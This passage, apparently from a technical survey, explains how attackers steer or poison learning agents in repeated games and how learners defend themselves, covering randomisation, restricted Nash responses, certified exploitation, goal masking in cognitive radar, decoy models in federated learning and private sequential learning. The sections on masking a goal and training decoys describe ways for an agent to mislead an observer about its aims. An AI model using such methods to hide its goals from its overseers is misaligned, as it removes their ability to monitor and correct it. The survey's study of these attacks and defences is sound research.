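An attacker may also benefit from helping a learner that doesn't try to shape it. Garcia Segura and colleagues tested a stag hunt, in which two players earn 4 points each if both hunt a stag and 1 each if both hunt a hare, while a player who hunts the stag alone gets nothing. Two ordinary learners averaged 1.30 each, while an attacker and a learner averaged 3.96 each. In another test, they raised the attacker's reward for mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma from 3 points to 6. The attacker then led the learner to cooperate and cooperated in return, and the learner averaged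 2.86 points instead of 0.10.

Cooperation between the players isn't always good for everyone else. If they were firms setting prices, it could amount to the collusion described earlier.

### Teaching a learner a chosen policy

Some attackers want a learner to adopt a particular policy, whether or not it benefits them directly. In *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues (2023) studied an attacker that controls one of two agents while the other learns. The attacker can't alter the learner's rewards or observations. It looks for the smallest change to its own agent's normal behaviour that makes the target policy the learner's best response.

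In the simplest example, the attacker's agent plays $a$ or $b$, and the learner can play $a$, play $b$ or do nothing. The learner earns 1 point for matching the attacker's agent, 0 for failing to match it, and $r$ for doing nothing. The attacker's agent normally plays $a$ every time, so the learner would learn to play $a$.

Suppose the attacker wants the learner to do nothing, and $r$ is 0.6. If the attacker's agent plays $a$ 55% of the time and $b$ 45%, the learner can earn at most 0.55 by trying to match, so it does best to do nothing. But if $r$ were below 0.5, no behaviour by the attacker's agent would work, because the learner could always match at least half the time by choosing the more common action. An attacker that could change the learner's rewards could succeed even then, by raising $r$ above 1.

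In larger environments, the attacker's behaviour also affects which situations the learner encounters. Mohammadi and colleagues proved that this makes it NP-hard to decide whether any successful attack exists. The attacker can find the best attack efficiently when its actions affect only the learner's rewards and the learner can reach every situation. For other cases, the researchers designed a method that calculates how often each situation arises, changes the attacker's policy slightly and then recalculates.

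Two small simulations tested the method. In one, the learner moved between nine locations, and the attacker wanted it always to go right. In the other, the learner managed a warehouse, and the attacker controlled demand and tried to make the learner restock to a chosen level. The method found attacks that required smaller changes in behaviour than those found by simpler methods. Attacks became harder when the learner found its best response less precisely, and when the attacker's agent had to behave normally part of the time.

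Mohammadi and colleagues also used neural networks in a game where the learner tries to reach a goal and the attacker wants it to stop a certain distance away. They trained five attackers for each setting and five new learners against each attacker. When the attackers' training put enough weight on the target policy, the learners followed it more closely than when they faced an attacker that moved at random or used a simple hand-written strategy.

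The attacker in these experiments chooses one policy and keeps to it while the learner trains, so it relies on commitment rather than on the learner's slow adaptation. Low swap regret would not protect the learner, because the target policy is its best response during training. The learner is harmed later, if it keeps that policy after the other agent returns to its normal behaviour.

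## Does randomising, or limiting how far one adapts, protect a learner?

A deterministic learner can lose a point in every round of matching pennies, because an attacker that knows its learning rule can predict its next move. Randomising hides the move, but the attacker may still know the rule and the probabilities it produces.

### What a random draw hides

Follow-the-perturbed-leader makes its next move harder to predict by adding random noise to follow-the-leader's running totals before each round. In matching pennies, suppose the learner draws a number uniformly between $-R$ and $R$, adds it to heads' lead over tails, and shows heads if the result is positive. If the attacker has shown heads $n$ more times than tails, heads leads by $2n$ points and the learner shows heads with probability $\tfrac12 + n/R$.

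The attacker then expects to win $2n/R$ points by showing tails and to lose the same amount by showing heads. As long as $n$ stays between $-R/2$ and $R/2$, its expected winnings over $T$ rounds add up to

$$\frac{T-n_T^2}{R},$$

where $n_T$ is the value of $n$ at the end of the game. The order of the moves makes no difference, and the attacker does best to finish with equal numbers of heads and tails. In a game of 10,000 rounds with $R = 200$, it wins at most 50 points, compared with 10,000 against a deterministic learner.

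More noise would reduce the attacker's winnings further, but the learner would take longer to respond to an opponent that really favoured one side. The learner's regret is at most $R/4 + T/R$. This bound is lowest when $R = 2\sqrt T$, where it equals $\sqrt T$. Over 10,000 rounds that is 100 points, compared with the earlier bound of 118 for multiplicative weights.

The learner has to draw new noise every round. If it drew one number at the start and kept it, it would be playing follow-the-leader with a fixed handicap, which the attacker could find by watching when the learner switched sides. The attacker would lose at most two rounds before it could predict every later move.

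Seeing the current probabilities gives an attacker no further advantage, because the calculation above already assumes that it knows them. Predicting the draws is far more valuable. An attacker that could predict one draw in a hundred would win about 100 points over 10,000 rounds from those draws alone. Computers usually produce random numbers with a deterministic generator, so if the generator's starting value leaks, the learner is effectively deterministic.

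People who randomise in their heads have a similar weakness. In *Humans fail to outwit adaptive rock, paper, scissors opponents*, adults played 300 rounds against one of eight programs, each of which exploited a different pattern in their moves. Participants noticed when a program exploited a simple bias, and some exploited the program in return. When a program exploited a more complex pattern, participants failed to break the pattern and kept losing.

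### Steering a learner that randomises

Randomising helps much less in games that are not zero-sum. Multiplicative weights and follow-the-perturbed-leader are both mean-based, and the attack on mean-based rules depends on which action leads over hundreds of rounds. Over that many rounds, the luck of individual draws mostly averages out. If the learner plays right with probability 0.9 in each of 400 rounds, it will play right 360 times, give or take 6. This is why the attack in the three-column game also worked against multiplicative weights.

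### Randomising the rule itself

A learner could also try to hide its rule by choosing part of it at random.

Randomising the **learning rate** does little against attacks that work at any rate. In matching pennies, an attacker that alternates heads and tails wins half the learning rate per round from multiplicative weights. If the learner tosses a coin at the start to choose a rate of 0.01 or 0.1, the attacker averages 0.0275 points a round without finding out which rate was chosen. The attack in the three-column game also works at any rate for which the learning rule is mean-based.

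Randomising the **memory length** makes more difference. Suppose a follow-the-leader learner in the three-column game tosses a coin at the start to decide whether to remember the whole game or only the last ten rounds. The attacker plays top for 500 rounds and then switches to bottom. With the short memory, the learner moves to right in round 502 and would move to middle in round 506, which would lose the attacker 2 points a round. With the long memory, the learner is still playing left in round 502, so the attacker can tell from that one move which learner it faces. If the learner plays right, the attacker goes back to top and ends up losing 18 points in total. If the learner plays left, the attacker continues and gains 898. On average, the coin toss halves the attacker's profit.

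The learner would defeat this attack if it tossed the coin again every round, because it would then play middle in about half of the later rounds. But randomising between two deterministic rules hides the next move only when the rules disagree, and the same learner would do badly in matching pennies. If it shows heads whenever its totals are level, an attacker that alternates tails and heads wins half a point a round. In every odd round, both memories contain equal numbers of heads and tails, so the learner shows heads whichever one it uses.

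These calculations cover two small games and are not general results. The evidence about randomising the choice among rules is stronger. In *Hedged learning*, Chang and Kaelbling (2005) used EXP3 to choose among fixed actions and complete learning rules. The learner has to follow a learning rule for many rounds before judging it, because it takes time to see what the rule can earn.

In one experiment, two learners of different designs each played 200,000 rounds of matching pennies against an opponent that was also learning. The simpler learner kept to each option it chose for 500 rounds, even when that option was "always heads". The opponent adapted within each stretch, and the learner lost 96,154 points, or 0.48 a round. In the layered design, one copy of EXP3 chose individual moves, and another decided whether to use that copy or a slower rule. This learner lost 8,996 points, or 0.045 a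 round.

The two designs had similar regret, at 34,761 and 29,661. The simpler design's regret compares it with options that also ran for 500 rounds at a time, and those options did just as badly. Chang and Kaelbling proved that the layered design earns close to the minimax value in a long game.

Their opponents reacted to the learner or changed strategy on a schedule, but none planned against the method of choosing rules. EXP3 is mean-based, so in a game that is not zero-sum, an attacker might be able to steer the choice of rule the same way it steers the choice of action.

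### The "get taught and exploited" problem

A learner can also protect itself by limiting how far it adapts. In a zero-sum game, a player that always uses its equilibrium strategy guarantees itself the minimax value, but it may earn nothing extra from a weak opponent. If it adapts to the opponent's mistakes, an attacker that made those mistakes on purpose can exploit it. Tuomas Sandholm named this the "get taught and exploited" problem.

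In rock-paper-scissors, for example, suppose a win is worth 1 point and a loss is worth -1. The learner starts by playing each move with equal probability, and the attacker plays rock every time. The attacker loses nothing on average, because every move averages zero against an even mix. Once the learner has moved to paper, the attacker plays scissors and wins every round until the learner changes again.

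Ganzfried and Sun (2016), in *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games*, describe a poker version in which a player bets very cautiously at first, then becomes aggressive when the opponent starts to exploit its caution. They note that the player need not have planned this. It may have looked cautious only because it was dealt poor cards, then realised how it looked and used that impression. A learner therefore needs protection even if it has no reason to suspect deception.

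### Restricted Nash responses

A restricted Nash response, which Michael Johanson and colleagues introduced in 2007, is a compromise between exploiting a model of the opponent and playing safely. The learner assumes that its opponent must follow the model with probability $p$ and can otherwise choose its strategy freely, then plays its equilibrium strategy for this modified game. The result is the ordinary equilibrium strategy when $p = 0$ and a best response to the model when $p = 1$.

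The next table shows the result in rock-paper-scissors when the model predicts rock every time.

| $p$ | Learner's strategy | Average if the model is right | Worst possible average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Even mix | 0 | 0 |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Paper 2/3, rock 1/3 | 2/3 | −1/3 |
| Above 2/3 | Always paper | 1 | −1 |

In the middle row, the learner gets two-thirds of the available profit while taking one-third of the risk. It could also limit its loss to 1/3 by playing paper a third of the time and mixing all three moves evenly otherwise, but it would then earn only 1/3 from an opponent that always played rock. The restricted response does better because it never plays scissors, which loses to rock, and still plays rock often enough to defend against scissors.

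In *Safe Equilibrium*, Ganzfried (2022) explains that a restricted Nash response is also the best reply to the model among all strategies that guarantee at least the minimax value minus $\varepsilon$. A learner can therefore think of $p$ as setting a limit on its losses. Ganzfried and Sun report that setting $p$ to 0.95 or 0.99 typically worked well in poker, where the learner exploited the model nearly as well as with a full best response and at much less risk. The same values would give no protection in the table above, so the right setting depends on the game.

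In some games, there is no favourable compromise between exploiting a rival and protecting oneself. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs (2024)* examines matching pennies. If the learner expects heads and shows heads with probability $(1+\lambda)/2$, it earns $\lambda$ when it is right and loses $\lambda$ when it is wrong. It could have earned 1 in either case, so it falls short by $1-\lambda$ when right and $1+\lambda$ when wrong. These shortfalls always add up to 2, so reducing one increases the other by the same amount.

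### Risking only what the opponent has given away

A restricted response limits the loss per round, but small losses can still add up to a large total. Ganzfried and Sandholm proposed methods that let the learner risk only what it has already gained from its opponent's mistakes. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies (2023)* explains that these methods depend on "gift" strategies and keep a running count of the gifts received.

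In one form of this idea, the learner starts with a budget $k_1 = 0$. In each round, it chooses a mixed strategy $p_t$ that cannot lose more than $k_t$ relative to its minimax value $v$. After seeing the attacker's move $a_t$, it updates the budget:

$$k_{t+1}=k_t+u_L(a_t,p_t)-v.$$

The budget never falls below zero, and it always equals the learner's total expected payoff so far in excess of the minimax value. The learner's expected final payoff is therefore never less than it could have guaranteed. The update uses the expected payoff of $p_t$ rather than the actual result, so that good luck isn't counted as a gift.

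In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, this learner plays an even mix of the three moves and never adapts, even if its opponent plays rock a thousand times. Every move averages zero against an even mix, so the opponent cannot give the learner anything. The opponent could do so if the rules also let it forfeit a round and lose a point.

| Round | Budget | Learner plays | Opponent plays | Expected payoff |
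|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Even mix | Rock | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | Even mix | Forfeit | +1 |
| 3 | 1 | Paper | Rock | +1 |
| 4 | 2 | Paper | Scissors | −1 |
| 5 | 1 | Paper | Scissors | −1 |
| 6 | 0 | Even mix | Scissors | 0 |

An attacker can still feign weakness and then punish the learner, but it only wins back what it gave away.

Allowing a very small overall loss changes the result for ordinary rock-paper-scissors. *Best of Both Worlds* (Müller, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) develops a method that risks losing only a constant amount over $T$ rounds but can still win an amount proportional to $T$. A no-regret rule alone risks a loss of order $\sqrt T$.

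Müller and colleagues' learner mixes its equilibrium strategy with a no-regret rule. It starts with a tiny weight on the no-regret rule and doubles it whenever, by its records, the equilibrium strategy is earning much less than some fixed action would. Payoffs range from 0 to 1, so suppose a win counts as 1, a tie as 1/2 and a loss as 0. In phase $k$, the learner can fall at most $2^{k-1}$ points behind the equilibrium strategy, and it moves to the next phase only after gaining at least $2^{k-1}$ points on it. After three phases, it is at least $1+2+4=7$ points ahead, and it can fall back at most 8 in the fourth. In expectation, it is therefore never more than 1 point behind the equilibrium strategy overall.

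The learner adapts slowly. With the paper's settings and a game of a million rounds, it would need roughly 230,000 rounds to commit fully to the no-regret rule against an opponent that always showed rock. In a game of 10,000 rounds, it would still give the even mix a weight of about 93% at the end. It is guaranteed to profit only against opponents that don't react to its play. The method also requires an equilibrium strategy that uses every action, so that the learner can try all its options without extra risk.

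### Limiting adaptation in neural networks

Most of these methods require the learner to calculate its worst possible loss, which is usually impractical for a neural network. In *Safe adaptation in multiagent competition*, Shen and How (2022) tried to limit the loss through training instead. The learner and its opponent controlled different parts of one simulated robot, and the learner tried to move it forward while the opponent tried to move it backward.

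The learner built a model of a new opponent from only ten episodes against it. Training kept this model close to a group of five opponents the learner had practised against earlier. The learner then trained against the model, while a second opponent trained to exploit the learner as it changed.

In the next table, an adaptation score of 1 means the learner adapts as well as one trained directly against the new opponent, and a robustness score of 1 means it is as robust as one trained only against the earlier group.

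| Robot | Model | Adaptation | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | Close to earlier opponents | 0.50 | 1.01 |
| Swimmer | No such limit | 0.67 | −0.92 |
| Ant | Close to earlier opponents | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Ant | No such limit | 0.76 | −0.60 |

The limit reduced adaptation by about a quarter in each case and greatly improved robustness. However, the robustness score comes from one trained opponent, and a better one might have found weaknesses it missed. Shen and How also chose their training settings using results against both test opponents, so the scores may be somewhat optimistic.

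### Certified exploitation

In games small enough to calculate, a learner can check its worst possible loss before it uses a new strategy. In July 2026, Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, presented a method that does this:

1. The learner counts the opponent's actions in different kinds of situation and looks for frequencies that differ clearly from equilibrium play.
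2. It builds a cautious model that includes only the confirmed differences, each at the smallest size consistent with the evidence.
3. It calculates restricted responses to this model for several values of $p$.
4. For each response, it calculates how much a perfect opponent could win, and it rejects any response that exceeds a fixed budget.

The check in step 4 doesn't use the model, so a wrong model can reduce the learner's profit but cannot increase its expected loss beyond the budget.

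Li and Huang tested the method in Leduc hold'em, a six-card poker game, against 24 flawed opponents that didn't adapt. Each match lasted 800 hands, and the budget was 0.15 chips a hand. The table shows the average gain over the last fifth of the hands and the most a perfect opponent could have won from any strategy the learner used.

| Learner's method | Gain per hand | Worst possible loss per hand |
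|---|---|---|
| Best response with perfect knowledge of the opponent | 1.169 | 6.11 |
| Best response to the model half the time, equilibrium otherwise | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Restricted response with $p$ fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.143 |
| Certified restricted response | 0.209 | 0.150 |

The certified learner earned about 18% of what it could have earned with perfect knowledge. The simple mixture earned slightly more, but a perfect opponent could have won nearly 14 times the budget from it. The fixed restricted response earned almost as much as the certified learner and stayed within the budget, though nothing in the method guaranteed this. When Li and Huang raised $p$ to 0.7 in a smaller test, the restricted response exceeded the budget by 65%.

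They also tested an attacker that feigned weakness and then played a best response to the learner. The certified learner lost 0.009 chips a hand, while the same learner without a budget lost 1.25.

The main drawback of this safety is that the learner misses weaknesses it cannot confirm. It needs about 1,000 observations to confirm that an opponent takes some action 28% of the time rather than 10%, but 800 hands provided only 40 to 155 for each kind of situation. Against 12 opponents whose errors were small and widespread, one version of the method found something to exploit in only one opponent after 800 hands and in seven after 5,000. In a larger version of the game, three opponents made rare but serious mistakes worth at least 1.30 chips a hand to a perfect player, and the certified learner gained nothing from them.

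A learner could gather evidence faster by testing its opponent, but testing is also risky. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring (2026)* therefore applies the same kind of loss limit to every strategy the learner uses, including those meant only to gather information.

Li and Huang's budget applies to each hand separately, so it permits an expected loss of up to 120 chips over 800 hands. Their learner keeps its counts for the whole match, so a feigned weakness stays in the record after the attacker stops feigning it. The losses in their tests were far below the limit, but unlike the gift method, their method doesn't require the attacker to give anything away first. It also depends on an exact calculation of a perfect opponent's reply, which Li and Huang have not yet extended to full-sized poker.

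### Restraint in games that are not zero-sum

Safe exploitation protects the learner's own payoff, and in a zero-sum game this also limits the attacker's payoff. In other games, an attacker can profit while leaving the learner's guaranteed payoff intact. In the three-column game, the learner can guarantee zero by always playing right. The attack on follow-the-leader left the learner only one point below that, so limiting the learner's total loss to one point would not have prevented the attack.

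Caution can even help the attacker. Ganzfried considers a game of chicken in which a crash costs each driver 10 points, and a driver who swerves alone loses 1 point to the other. Ganzfried's method makes the learner swerve every time if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that its opponent simply wants to hurt it. An attacker that knows this can drive straight and win a point in every round.

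## Does hiding the learning rule protect a learner?

Most attacks on a learner depend on knowing something about it, so the learner may try to hide its learning rule, its goal (its payoffs or the limits on its resources), or the state it has reached, such as its running totals or the price it has settled on, from its rivals. As early as 2006, Marco Barreno and colleagues included secrecy and disinformation among the defences for machine-learning systems.

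Keeping the rule secret doesn't necessarily hide the learner's state. In matching pennies, the payoff totals that a follow-the-leader learner keeps depend only on the attacker's own moves, so an attacker that guesses the rule also knows the state. Conversely, a firm could publish its method of testing prices and still hide the best price from a competitor that never sees how customers respond.

### Masking a goal

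Researchers have studied goal masking mainly for radar. A "cognitive" radar adapts its signals to the targets it tracks. A target such as a drone can manoeuvre in different ways, record the radar's responses and infer the radar's goal from them, which is a form of inverse reinforcement learning. Knowing the goal would help the target predict and jam later signals. In *Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry (2022) propose that the radar deliberately choose slightly worse responses so that the target infers the radar's goal poorly.

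That method comes from economics. Suppose the radar divides its attention between two drones. In period $k$, the vector $\alpha_k$ gives how much of the radar's budget a unit of attention to each drone uses, and $\beta_k$ gives the amount of attention the radar chooses for each. The radar maximises its utility $U(\beta_k)$ within a budget of 1, so $\alpha_k\cdot\beta_k \le 1$. If, in each of two periods, the other period's choice would have used less of the budget than the radar's actual choice, the two choices contradict each other and no utility function of this kind can explain them. An observer can have more confidence in a utility function that is further from such a contradiction.

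Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, calls this distance the feasibility margin, $M$. To hide its utility, the radar replaces its best responses $\beta_k$ with masked responses $\zeta_k$ that solve

$$\min_{\zeta}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\bigl[U(\beta_k)-U(\zeta_k)\bigr]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \alpha_k\cdot\zeta_k\le 1,\quad M(\zeta)\le(1-\eta)\,M(\beta).$$

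The radar shrinks the margin by a chosen amount while giving up as little utility as it can. The masking coefficient $\eta$ ranges from 0 (no masking) to 1, where the radar's true utility only just passes the observer's test.

A small example shows what the radar loses by hiding. Suppose each unit of attention uses 1 unit of the radar's budget for the first drone and 2 for the second, and these rates swap in the next period. The radar's utility is the square root of the product of the amounts of attention it gives the two drones. The table uses a simplified margin, the amount by which the other period's choice would exceed the budget.

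| Masking | Attention to the cheaper drone | Attention to the dearer drone | Margin | Utility lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Half ($\eta = 0.5$) | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.125 | 1.4% |
| Full ($\eta = 1$) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 5.7% |

Halving the margin causes only a quarter of the loss that removing it does, because small departures from an optimum cause very little loss. Krishnamurthy likewise reports, from earlier numerical work, that small sacrifices in performance can significantly mask a radar's utility.

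The 2022 paper studies a slightly different problem, in which the target already knows the radar's utility and wants to learn its budget. The radar acts as if its budget limits were $\tilde\gamma_k$ instead of the true limits $\gamma_k$, and chooses the smallest change, measured by $\sum_k(\tilde\gamma_k-\gamma_k)^2$, that shrinks the margin by the factor $1-\eta$. Pattanayak and colleagues simulated 100 periods with values of $\eta$ from 0.05 to 0.95. The radar had to depart further from its budget as $\eta$ rose, and they describe the departures as small compared with the damage to the target's estimate. But they measured that damage by $\eta$, which the radar chooses, so the simulation doesn't show how badly the target would predict the radar's next signal.

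The prediction might be quite good. In the table, a fully masked radar always gives both drones equal attention. An observer would wrongly conclude that the radar wants equal coverage, but would correctly predict its next response. The mask helps only if the radar later drops it. If the costs changed to 1 and 4, the observer would expect 0.2 units of attention for each drone, while an unmasked radar would choose 0.5 and 0.125.

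An observer that knows about the masking can sometimes undo it. For example, if it knows that $\eta$ is 0.5, it can double the margin it sees to recover the original. Full masking is harder to undo because many different goals then lead to the same behaviour. Pattanayak and colleagues leave the case of an informed adversary to future work.

### Learning behind a decoy

Covert optimisation hides the state a learner has reached. *Controlling Federated Learning for Covertness* (Jain and Krishnamurthy, 2023) applies it to federated learning, in which a central server sends a model to many devices, the devices train it on their own data, and the server combines the results. An eavesdropper posing as one of the devices sees every model the server sends but not the combined results. If the server sends only its real model, the eavesdropper ends up with a copy.

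The server therefore trains a decoy model as well and sends one or the other in each round. Jain and Krishnamurthy assume that the eavesdropper can sort the models into two sequences but doesn't know which is real. It estimates the probability that sequence $I$ is real as

$$P(I)=\frac{\sum_{t\in I} i_t}{\sum_{t} i_t},$$

where $i_t$ is the weight it gives to round $t$. In the 2023 paper, every round has the same weight, so the eavesdropper bets on the model it has seen more often. The server has to finish training the real model while sending the decoy in most rounds.

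Timing matters because a training round succeeds only if the devices provide enough data. Under the best policy, the server trains the real model when the number of updates that model still needs is above a threshold, and sends the decoy when the number is below it. The threshold is lower when more devices are available, so the server does most of its learning then. It spends more time misleading the eavesdropper as the real model nears completion.

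In the 2023 experiment, 20 devices trained a model to recognise toxic comments. The server had 45 rounds to make 16 successful updates. A training round succeeded 10% of the time when a quarter of the devices were available, 43% when half were, and 95% when all were. At these rates, a server that trained the real model continuously until it was finished would need about 37 rounds on average, so the eavesdropper would see the real model far more often than the decoy. If the server prioritised rounds with the most devices available, it could finish the real model using about 22 rounds, just under half of the 45.

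In *Structured Reinforcement Learning for Incentivized Stochastic Covert Optimization* (Jain and Krishnamurthy, 2024), the server pays the devices for their data. The eavesdropper sees the payments and uses them as the weights $i_t$, so the server can make a decoy more convincing by paying more for it. This experiment had 35 devices, 100 rounds and 45 required updates. Guessing would be 50% accurate in both experiments.

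| Experiment | Server's policy | Server's accuracy | Eavesdropper's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, eavesdropper has no toxic examples | Finish training, then send decoys | 84% | 83% |
| | Threshold policy | 81% | 52% |
| 2023, 10% of eavesdropper's examples are toxic | Finish training, then send decoys | 82% | 83% |
| | Threshold policy | 81% | 69% |
| 2024, with payments | Finish training, then send decoys | 91% | 89% |
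| | Threshold policy | 90% | 54% |
| | Random choices | 52% | 53% |

The threshold policy lowered the server's accuracy by at most three percentage points. With payments, the server spent 254 units under this policy, compared with 300 under the policy of training first.

These results depend heavily on the eavesdropper being naive. One that knew the server's policy would choose the model with the smaller share of the rounds or payments, and would usually be right. The server could respond by randomising which model gets the larger share, but the eavesdropper would still have only two models to test. If one model classifies 81% of comments correctly and the other 52%, testing both on 20 labelled comments, half of them toxic, would identify the better one about 97% of the time.

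In the first scenario, the eavesdropper has no toxic examples, so it cannot run such a test. In the second, the server knows exactly which examples the eavesdropper has and trains the decoy to do well on them. Jain and Krishnamurthy acknowledge that a server may not know this, and that they have not verified that an eavesdropper would initially consider both sequences equally likely.

### The price of provable concealment

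In *Private Sequential Learning*, Tsitsiklis, Xu and Xu (2018) study how much extra effort a learner needs to hide its answer from an eavesdropper that knows its method. In their example, a firm looks for the most profitable price of a new product by asking customers about test prices. Each test reveals whether the best price is higher or lower. A competitor can find out which prices the firm tests, perhaps by joining the surveys, but doesn't see the results.

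Suppose the best price lies between $0 and $100, the firm wants to find it to within 5 cents, and the competitor would be satisfied with an estimate within $5. Ordinary bisection halves the remaining range with every test and takes 10 tests, but the last few reveal the answer. If the firm instead tested 1,000 evenly spaced prices, its choice of tests would reveal nothing, because it wouldn't depend on the results.

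A method with decoys needs fewer tests, 27 in total. The firm first tests ten pairs of prices, spread evenly over the range, with the two prices in each pair 10 cents apart. If the best price lies between the two prices of a pair, the firm has already found it and runs a bisection somewhere else as a decoy. Otherwise, it bisects the $10 stretch that contains the best price. As far as the competitor can tell, any of the ten pairs could still contain the best price.

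Tsitsiklis and colleagues prove that such a strategy is close to the best possible under their definition of privacy. Measure prices as fractions of the whole range, and let $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ be the widths of the intervals to which the firm and the competitor want to narrow the price. If the competitor may succeed with probability at most $1/L$, the smallest sufficient number of tests $N$ satisfies

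$$\log_2\frac{\delta}{\epsilon}+2L-4\;\le\;N\;\le\;\log_2\frac{1}{L\epsilon}+2L.$$

In the example, $\epsilon = 0.001$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $L = 10$, so the firm needs between 23 and 27 tests. Privacy adds at most about $2L$ tests to the number ordinary bisection needs.

This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because it concerns the prices that are hardest to guess. If every price is equally likely to be best, the best price has only a 1% chance of lying inside one of the ten pairs. A competitor that always guesses that the best price lies where the firm ran its bisection would be right about 99% of the time.

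The firm can keep the competitor's average success at 10% by dividing the range into ten equal parts, finding which one contains the best price, and then running the same bisection in all ten, so that the competitor sees ten identical patterns. *Query Complexity of Bayesian Private Learning* (2019) calls this strategy replicated bisection. In the example, the firm needs 9 tests to find the right part and 7 in each of the ten parts, or 79 in total.

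| Method | Number of tests | Competitor's average chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bisection | 10 | Close to 100% |
| Ten pairs, then bisection | 27 | About 99% |
| Replicated bisection | 79 | 10% |
| Test every price | 1,000 | 10% |

The higher number of tests is largely unavoidable. The 2019 paper shows that when the best price is random, the number of tests must grow roughly as $L\log_2(\delta/\epsilon)$, so privacy multiplies the number of tests instead of adding to it. Xu, Xu and Yang (2021), in *Learner-Private Convex Optimization*, found the same difference when each test reveals the slope of the profit curve as well as its direction. A competitor usually has some idea of which prices are plausible, so the higher figure seems more relevant to a firm.

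Hiding several quantities at once can take fewer queries than hiding one. Xu and colleagues extended their worst-case result to $d$ quantities that the learner can optimise separately, which replaces $L$ in the bounds with $L^{1/d}$. Reducing the eavesdropper's chance of finding two prices to 1 in 100 therefore takes about as many queries as reducing its chance of finding one to 1 in 10. Tang, Ho and Liu (2021), in *Optimal Query Complexity of Secure Stochastic Convex Optimization*, studied noisy feedback and found upper and lower bounds that match up to logarithmic factors.

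### A rival that takes part in the game

All these methods of hiding a state assume that the eavesdropper cannot see the feedback. But in a repeated game the rival often supplies the feedback, because the learner learns from the rival's moves. The learner then has a secret only if its results also depend on something the rival cannot see. Tsitsiklis and colleagues give the example of a shopper searching an online store for a product of the right size. The store sees which products the shopper views, but not whether the shopper finds them too large or too small.

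A rival can also choose its own tests, while an eavesdropper has to wait for the learner to reveal something. In the attack from Okumura described earlier, a seller sets a price of 0.3 to find out whether a buyer values an item at 0.2 or 0.4. A buyer who values it at 0.4 could hide this by refusing to buy, giving up 5,000 points over 50,000 rounds of probing. If the seller then set the price at 0.2 for the remaining 950,000 rounds, the buyer would keep about 190,000 points that it would otherwise have lost.

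Such masking can therefore benefit the buyer greatly, but the buyer has to abandon its learning rule, because the rule guaranteed regret of at most 2,000 points in that example. The seller could also repeat the test later, and the buyer would have to keep refusing. If the seller suspected masking, it could hold the price at 0.3 until refusing became worse for the buyer than buying.

Hiding the learning rule gives little protection against attacks that work on a whole family of rules, such as the attack on mean-based learners in the three-column game. An attacker that needs the details can often infer them from the learner's moves. If an advertiser uses bidding software supplied by the platform, the platform already knows the learning rule.

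Hiding the learning rule gives more protection against attacks that depend on the timing of individual choices, like the one by Dezfouli and colleagues, than against attacks that depend only on the direction of the learner's response. Attackers of the second kind need only a rough model of the learner.

### Security through secrecy

In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns how it works. Only the key should need to be secret, because users can easily replace a leaked key. Security engineers now apply this principle much more widely.

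A learner's closest equivalent of a key is its random draws, which it replaces in every round. The strategies of Tsitsiklis and colleagues follow the principle, because the competitor knows the firm's whole method and lacks only the test results and the random choices. The decoys in Jain and Krishnamurthy's experiments do not, because an eavesdropper that knows the policy can reverse its guess. A no-swap-regret rule also follows the principle, because even an attacker that knows the rule can get no more than its Stackelberg value in the long run.

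A learning rule is also harder to replace than a key. If a competitor learns how a firm's pricing software works, the firm may need months to develop and test a replacement. The competitor can start studying the new software as soon as the firm uses it, as in the arms race that Rocher and colleagues simulated.

The usual reply is that even imperfect secrecy is useful because it makes an attack harder. An attacker that has to test the learner first may need many rounds to recover the payoff it loses while testing, so the attack may not be worthwhile in a short game. An attacker like M-FOS also needs copies of its target, or a good simulation, to practise on. Secrecy is therefore most useful in short games, against rivals that get only one attempt, and for learners whose rules are unusual enough that no one has practised against them.

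Hiding the rule also helps in a game that lasts long enough for a no-swap-regret rule to work, because it delays exploitation in the early rounds, when such a rule offers little protection. A learner can keep its rule secret and still choose one that would be safe if it became public. But secrecy makes a weak rule look safe, because a learner that has not yet lost anything can't tell whether its rule is sound or its rivals haven't worked it out.

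Some defences work only if the rival knows about them. If a seller didn't know that Okumura's buyer would leave for good, it might raise its price anyway, and both sides would lose the trade. Similarly, an attacker may still try to mislead a defender that delays its responses if it doesn't know about the delay. A learner that relies on deterrence has to publish the part of its rule that deters rivals, but it can keep its payoffs and random draws secret.
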